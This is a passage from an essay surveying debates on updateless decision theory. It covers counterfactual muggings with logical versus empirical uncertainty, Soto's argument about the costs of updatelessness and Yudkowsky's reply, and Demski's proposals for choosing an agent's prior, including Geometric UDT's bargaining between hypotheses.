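Some of cousin_it's readers doubted that the case makes sense. Omega has to work out what you would do after verifying that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, you would discover that, so there seems to be no fact about what you would have done. A false statement implies everything, so "the digit is even" would then imply both that you would pay and that you wouldn't. A commenter proposed that Omega use whichever conclusion has the shorter proof, and cousin_it welcomed the idea. The reply was that this might penalise an agent merely because somebody finds a very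 short proof of what the digit is.

Readers also disagreed about whether the two kinds of uncertainty differ. One imagined a safe that holds an ordinary fact about the world and opens with a combination you can find by solving a mathematical problem, and argued that being ignorant of the contents feels just like being ignorant of the solution. Another answered that UDT assumes a fixed collection of possible worlds, and that the agent uses observations only to locate itself among them. A mathematical discovery changes the collection, and so changes how the agent values its whole plan. This commenter thought the puzzle broke an assumption of UDT, and leaned towards not paying.

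The second position seems better suited to the star, where it gives (B) for a coin and (A) for digits. It requires the agent to use the star as evidence about arithmetic but not about a toss.

### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no general rule about which facts to update on is likely to be satisfactory. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can adapt to the world it is in, but other agents can exploit that dependence, and it stops cooperating with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

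Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose whether to be aggressive or back down, and if both are aggressive, both get the worst outcome. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a clash, but an opponent who knows this will be aggressive and win. A player who commits to aggression without looking can't be exploited this way. But if both players commit, they will clash, even though each did what looked best under a prior in which the other would probably back down.

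Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If what the agent has learned affects how it makes that decision, others can exploit that too. If it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless. There are endless intermediate policies between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and which of them looks best depends on the agent's starting prior.

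Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in the picture of an agent that refuses to learn or is terrified of information. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to new information the way its past self would want it to react in that branch of possibility. Such an agent keeps cooperating with its other possible selves whatever it finds out, so information can't harm it and it never needs to stay ignorant.

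Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said that his talk of fear had been a caricature. He restated the trade-off as a choice about whether to let a future action depend on some fact. Agents with different priors will make this choice differently, and he knew of no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would end up with priors that let them cooperate.

Yudkowsky is right on the first point in the star case, because the person who chooses (B) knows the colour of the star and what it means, and has no reason to look away. But he doesn't specify who the "past self" is in his account of learning. Every past self who had seen the star would want (A) once it understood the terms. His formula leads to (B) only if the past self is an imaginary one who knows the rules of Omega's game but not the colour of Alpha Centauri, and choosing that self over a real one means choosing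 a prior.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a simple rule that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in muggings with ordinary coins. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in muggings based on mathematics, which seemed unlikely to be common.

Soto objected that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that there is a sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths of experience, and that even if all agents agreed on the boundary, some might gain an advantage by ignoring it. The commenter didn't see why the boundary was unclear, since one can count whatever the agent computes internally as logic.

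The case of the star and the three digits illustrates the worry. An agent that computes the digits itself would learn that they are 000 and choose (A), but an agent that infers them from the star would have to choose (B) because it relies on an observation, even though it is just as certain of the same mathematical fact. It isn't clear what the rule implies for an agent that reads the digits off a pocket calculator.

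### Proposals for choosing a prior

In his 2024 essay, Demski tries to let an agent learn from evidence while still paying in some muggings. He imagines that Nesov's Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. If value is proportional to money, the calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for paying, and more so if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin. He later admitted that the example persuades mainly those who already share that feeling.

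Demski considers requiring that an agent *eventually* act on everything it learns, though it may lag behind. For example, an agent that always judges by what it knew ten years ago pays Nesov's Omega if the toss took place this morning, and stops paying the weekly Omega after ten years. In the star case it chooses (A), as long as it first saw Alpha Centauri more than ten years ago. Fallenstein's 2010 view had much the same results, but here they come from a general requirement to learn. Demski does not firmly endorse the requirement, and it does not determine how long the lag should be.

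The "open-minded" version of updatelessness, which according to LessWrong goes back to a post of July 2023, offers another way to decide what should change your prior. One of its originators explained that an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about how to set priors. This is a reason to treat Omega's rules differently from the toss. When Omega explains the game, you become aware of possibilities that your prior had left out, whereas from the star's colour you learn only which of them came about. You may therefore add the game to your prior at odds of 999 to 1 and choose (B). But once you can conceive of Omega's game, you can also conceive of the rival, and you then have to decide how likely the rival was.

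Demski also argues that we don't know exactly what our own priors are. Suppose the builders of an AI have narrowed their prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be disastrous by the standards of the other. They would want the AI to find out which is right and act on that, not stick with an even mixture. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild (2026) similarly argues that in ordinary statistics, people are often uncertain which prior best represents their beliefs. He offers a method for finding suitable priors, but it yields several that could each be said to represent the same person's beliefs. His work isn't about updateless agents, but if it applies to them, two priors that could equally be called yours could disagree about the rival, and so about (B). The stability theorems of Demski and colleagues hold for any fixed prior, so they don't help to choose between the two.

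The most definite proposal so far is Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025). Its main example is an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Rainbows are easier to make, so a universe full of them is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that humans who value one thing want it just as much in the possible world where humans value the other. An updateless AI then expects 100 from always making rainbows and 95 from making whatever humans turn out to want, so it will make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

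Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, so no hypothesis ends up worse off than under updating. The agent still maximises expected value, but under a "fair" prior that comes out of the bargain instead of the "honest" prior it began with. One reader objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is correct. Demski answered that the even odds represent our ignorance of our true values, and that whatever those values are, the bargain serves them better than a policy that might ignore them completely.

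To apply this to the star case, we treat heads and tails as the two parties. The fallback is (A), which is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The heads party would lose everything by moving to (B), so the parties can't reach a bargain and the agent chooses (A). This amounts to acting on a prior that gives heads at least an even chance, when the correct probability is one in a thousand. Demski had already noticed in 2024 that bargaining is hard to apply to a one-sided mugging.

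Whether the agent chooses (A) or (B) depends on whether the prior treats the two results of Omega's coin toss as separate hypotheses or as parts of one. If "Omega is playing the star game" is a single hypothesis that includes the toss, then under it (B) is worth 0.999 and the fallback 0.001, so the agent gains 0.998 by choosing (B). Demski suggests weighting each party's gain by its probability, so that the result depends less on how the prior is divided. This makes no difference in the star case, because no weight can turn the heads party's loss into a gain.
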